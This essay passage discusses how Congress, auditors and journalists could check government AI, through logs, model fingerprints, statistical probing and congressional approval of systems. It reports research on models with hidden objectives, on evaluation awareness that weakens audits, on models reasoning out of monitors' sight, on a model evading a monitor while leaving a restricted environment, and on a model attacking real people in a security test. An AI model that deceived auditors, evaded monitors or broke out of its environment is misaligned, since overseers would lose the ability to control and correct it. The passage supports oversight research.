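Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls AI in national security a "double black box". The inner box is the AI system, whose outputs even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy. Rozenshtein points out that congressional staff lack the expertise to evaluate such a system, and that the executive controls the intelligence they would need to do so.

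Checking what a government's AI is built to do requires both access to the model and the ability to interpret it. A legislator with full clearance could receive a copy of the model but be unable to interpret the billions of numbers in it, while a researcher who could interpret some of them probably has no clearance.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, explains how the use of AI in national security affects the people who are supposed to restrain the executive. Government lawyers asked to approve an operation may be unable to trace the data behind it, especially if a contractor trained the model. Members of Congress may not know whether AI helped to write a key intelligence report or how much a weapon decided by itself, so they may not know which failures to investigate. They may also not be keen to find out, because both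 parties think the United States needs AI to compete with China.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI that would require reports like those it gets on covert action and notifications like those it gets when troops go into combat. Patel worries that those arrangements are designed for separate, identifiable events. A system that supports battlefield commanders may run day and night, and someone would have to define which of its thousands of outputs must be reported to Congress.

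But secrecy is easier to reduce than it looks. Congress once required officials to consider declassifying important opinions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The public learned from the redacted versions how certain programmes worked and whether agencies had followed the rules. Patel suggests doing the same with the inventories of high-impact national security AI that a presidential memorandum required in October 2024. Since then, policy has put more emphasis on speed. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a directive that also seeks deeper partnerships with AI companies. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a new process for advanced AI, with many details still confidential.

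Patel doubted in 2025 that AI companies would restrain national security agencies. Anthropic refused some uses seven months later, but the public learned the terms largely because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon over them.

### Questions, logs and fingerprints

Citizens can easily find ordinary bias in a government chatbot, without anyone's permission, by sending it paired requests for and against the government. If the chatbot refused 5 per cent of requests that favour the government and 10 per cent of those that oppose it, a newspaper that sent about 430 of each would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

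Rare behaviour is much harder to find. If a loyalty affected one request in 100,000, a thousand random requests would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one that revealed it. The newspaper would need about 300,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance. Agencies may not be able to do much better. If they can't see a supplier's code, data or model, OMB tells them to use other methods, such as sending queries and observing the answers.

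Logs record what a system did in real cases, but an inspector needs all of them and a way to read them. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and disclosed three. The search had missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first filter flagged, but found nothing else as serious. So a company with complete access to its own records at first missed one of the four incidents, and noticed it partly because an outsider had asked for files. An inspector general with twenty staff would also have to let AI do most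 of the reading, preferably from a different supplier.

Logs may also record less of a system's reasoning in future. Current systems often write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers read it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in December 2026 that newer models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six minutes.

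Standing instructions are the easiest part of an AI system to inspect, because they are usually in plain language. An auditor could quickly read a benefits system's instructions. She would then have to confirm that nobody adds text to them before they reach the model, and that the model running on the servers is the one she examined.

She can compute a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. If the file on the ministry's server has the same fingerprint as the one she examined, it is the same file. She also needs fingerprints of the instructions and the software around the model. But a dishonest ministry could keep the approved file on one machine and send claimants' cases to another, so she needs control of the servers, or hardware that reports what it is running in a way the ministry can't forge.

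An outsider who can see only an AI's answers can compare them statistically with those of a reference copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) with commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 gave measurably different answers from the versions Meta had released. Companies often compress models to save money, so a mismatch can be innocent. It would justify asking the ministry for an explanation, but on its own it is weak evidence of deception.

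### Looking for hidden aims

Even if a fingerprint shows that a model hasn't changed since its audit, the model may already have been harmful when it was audited. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress or the public could be confident that a system contains no "backdoors" that make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions. They don't yet have an answer, though one experiment suggests that auditors with enough access can sometimes find a hidden aim.

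In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, including by catering to their supposed biases, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. Four teams who did not know this aim then tried to discover it. The three that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, failed.

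This result is encouraging for auditors who can get a court order for access, but discouraging for journalists, who can't. It fits the finding that testers without access to a model's internals can miss a hidden loyalty. But four teams and one model are a small sample, and the experiment had no harmless model for comparison, so it can't show how often auditors would report a hidden loyalty where none exists. The teams also knew they were looking for something. The training data helped them a great deal, and a company that had deliberately built in a loyalty would have a strong motive to hand over different data.

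Models have since become better at recognising tests. In one AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网. If recognising a test makes a model behave well, a good result is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in a ministry.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an audit catches 60 per cent of secretly loyal models and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. Loyal models then pass 40 per cent of the time and harmless ones 95 per cent, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 and is decent evidence that a model is harmless. If loyal models recognise the audit and it catches only 10 per cent of them, the ratio rises to about 0.95, and the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass despite spending the same money.

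The 96 per cent figure does not show that the problem is that bad, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still do what it would have done anyway. Suspicion also helps a model deceive only if it is more common in tests than in real work. A model that suspected a test everywhere could not choose to behave well in tests and badly in a ministry. Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested seemed to influence a concrete choice, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

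Outsiders can't reliably check what a model is built to do by asking it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated a security test in which the model had tried to attack real people. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model believes the situation is simulated. Outsiders therefore learn more from a failed audit than from a passed one.

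AISI also tested whether a monitor that sees only a model's actions would detect it leaving a restricted computing environment. In the most weakly protected simulation, a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused in 64 per cent of runs. Of the attempts it did carry out, 45 per cent succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who ran these tests, conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties oversight relies on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

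AI companies mostly audit themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common among its models than the company believes. The rating may well be right, but a parliament worried about a company's chief executive would want somebody else to make the assessment, and to make it soon. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) and concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without effective intervention.

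### Should Congress approve the system first?

All of these checks depend on the executive giving outsiders access. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) proposes a way to give the executive a reason to do so. Congress would ban AI from the government functions most open to abuse unless Congress had approved the specific system. These functions could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic use of the military. Narrow AI tools would be exempt, as would development and testing.

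To lift the ban, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results, its permitted users and the changes officials could make later. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law approving that system. The law could include an expiry date or cancel the approval automatically if the executive broke a condition. Officials and suppliers who knowingly evaded the ban would face penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. If one AI system does most of a department's work, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

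Congress would need people who could judge the designs. O'Keefe proposes a new research office with technical experts, secure computers and staff cleared to examine classified systems. Each party would have its own experts there, so that neither had to trust the other's. The office and any prototypes that Congress paid for and then rejected would cost money, but probably not much compared with what the government spends on the systems.

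Delay is a more serious objection. Companies replace their leading models every few months, and Congress can take longer to pass a bill. Under O'Keefe's proposal, an approval could cover later security fixes and interface improvements without another vote. But replacing the model may change the system's behaviour more than any other update. Requiring a new vote for each replacement could leave prosecutors with an old model for a year, while allowing replacements without a vote would mean Congress had approved a model it hadn't seen.

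An opposition party could also block a good system to deny the president a success, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a determined minority. O'Keefe accepts that gridlock and polarisation are reasonable concerns. He replies that Congress already takes part in major weapons purchases, and that automating the executive without more oversight from Congress would probably be disastrous.

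His reply is strongest for work that people already do. If Congress deadlocks over a system for choosing whom to prosecute, human prosecutors would keep choosing, which is tolerable. A deadlock over defence against fast cyberattacks could do real damage, so the list of restricted functions should be short. I worry more here that a president whose party controls both chambers might get approval for anything. Even then, the approval would set out conditions that a court or a later Congress could enforce.

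At present, an agency that refuses access to its AI can usually go on using it. Under O'Keefe's proposed rule, the agency would have to show the system to Congress or do without it.

### What a refusal shows

A government's refusal to disclose its AI's instructions is usually weak evidence that it is post-democratic, because secrecy often has an innocent explanation. If 90 per cent of post-democratic governments and 75 per cent of ordinary democracies would refuse to show journalists the instructions of a military system, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and should hardly change an observer's mind.

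An outsider learns more by looking at whom the government refuses. A government can keep a system's details from the public and still let a cross-party committee examine it in a secure room, with little risk to secrecy. If it also refuses the committee, and the system only handles disability benefits, national security can't be the reason. If 50 per cent of post-democratic governments and 5 per cent of ordinary ones would do that, the refusal is ten times as likely from a post-democratic government. These figures are invented, but refusing the committee is stronger evidence than refusing only the public, and that doesn't depend on the exact figures. It also matters whether a judge can examine the reasons for refusal in private, and whether the government admits friendly inspectors while refusing others.

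If a government lets outsiders inspect its AI but chooses what to show them, that access is weak evidence that the system is sound. A ministry's refusal to allow inspection gives no information about what the system does, because the ministry may be hiding an instruction that favours its friends or may have lost track of what the instructions are.
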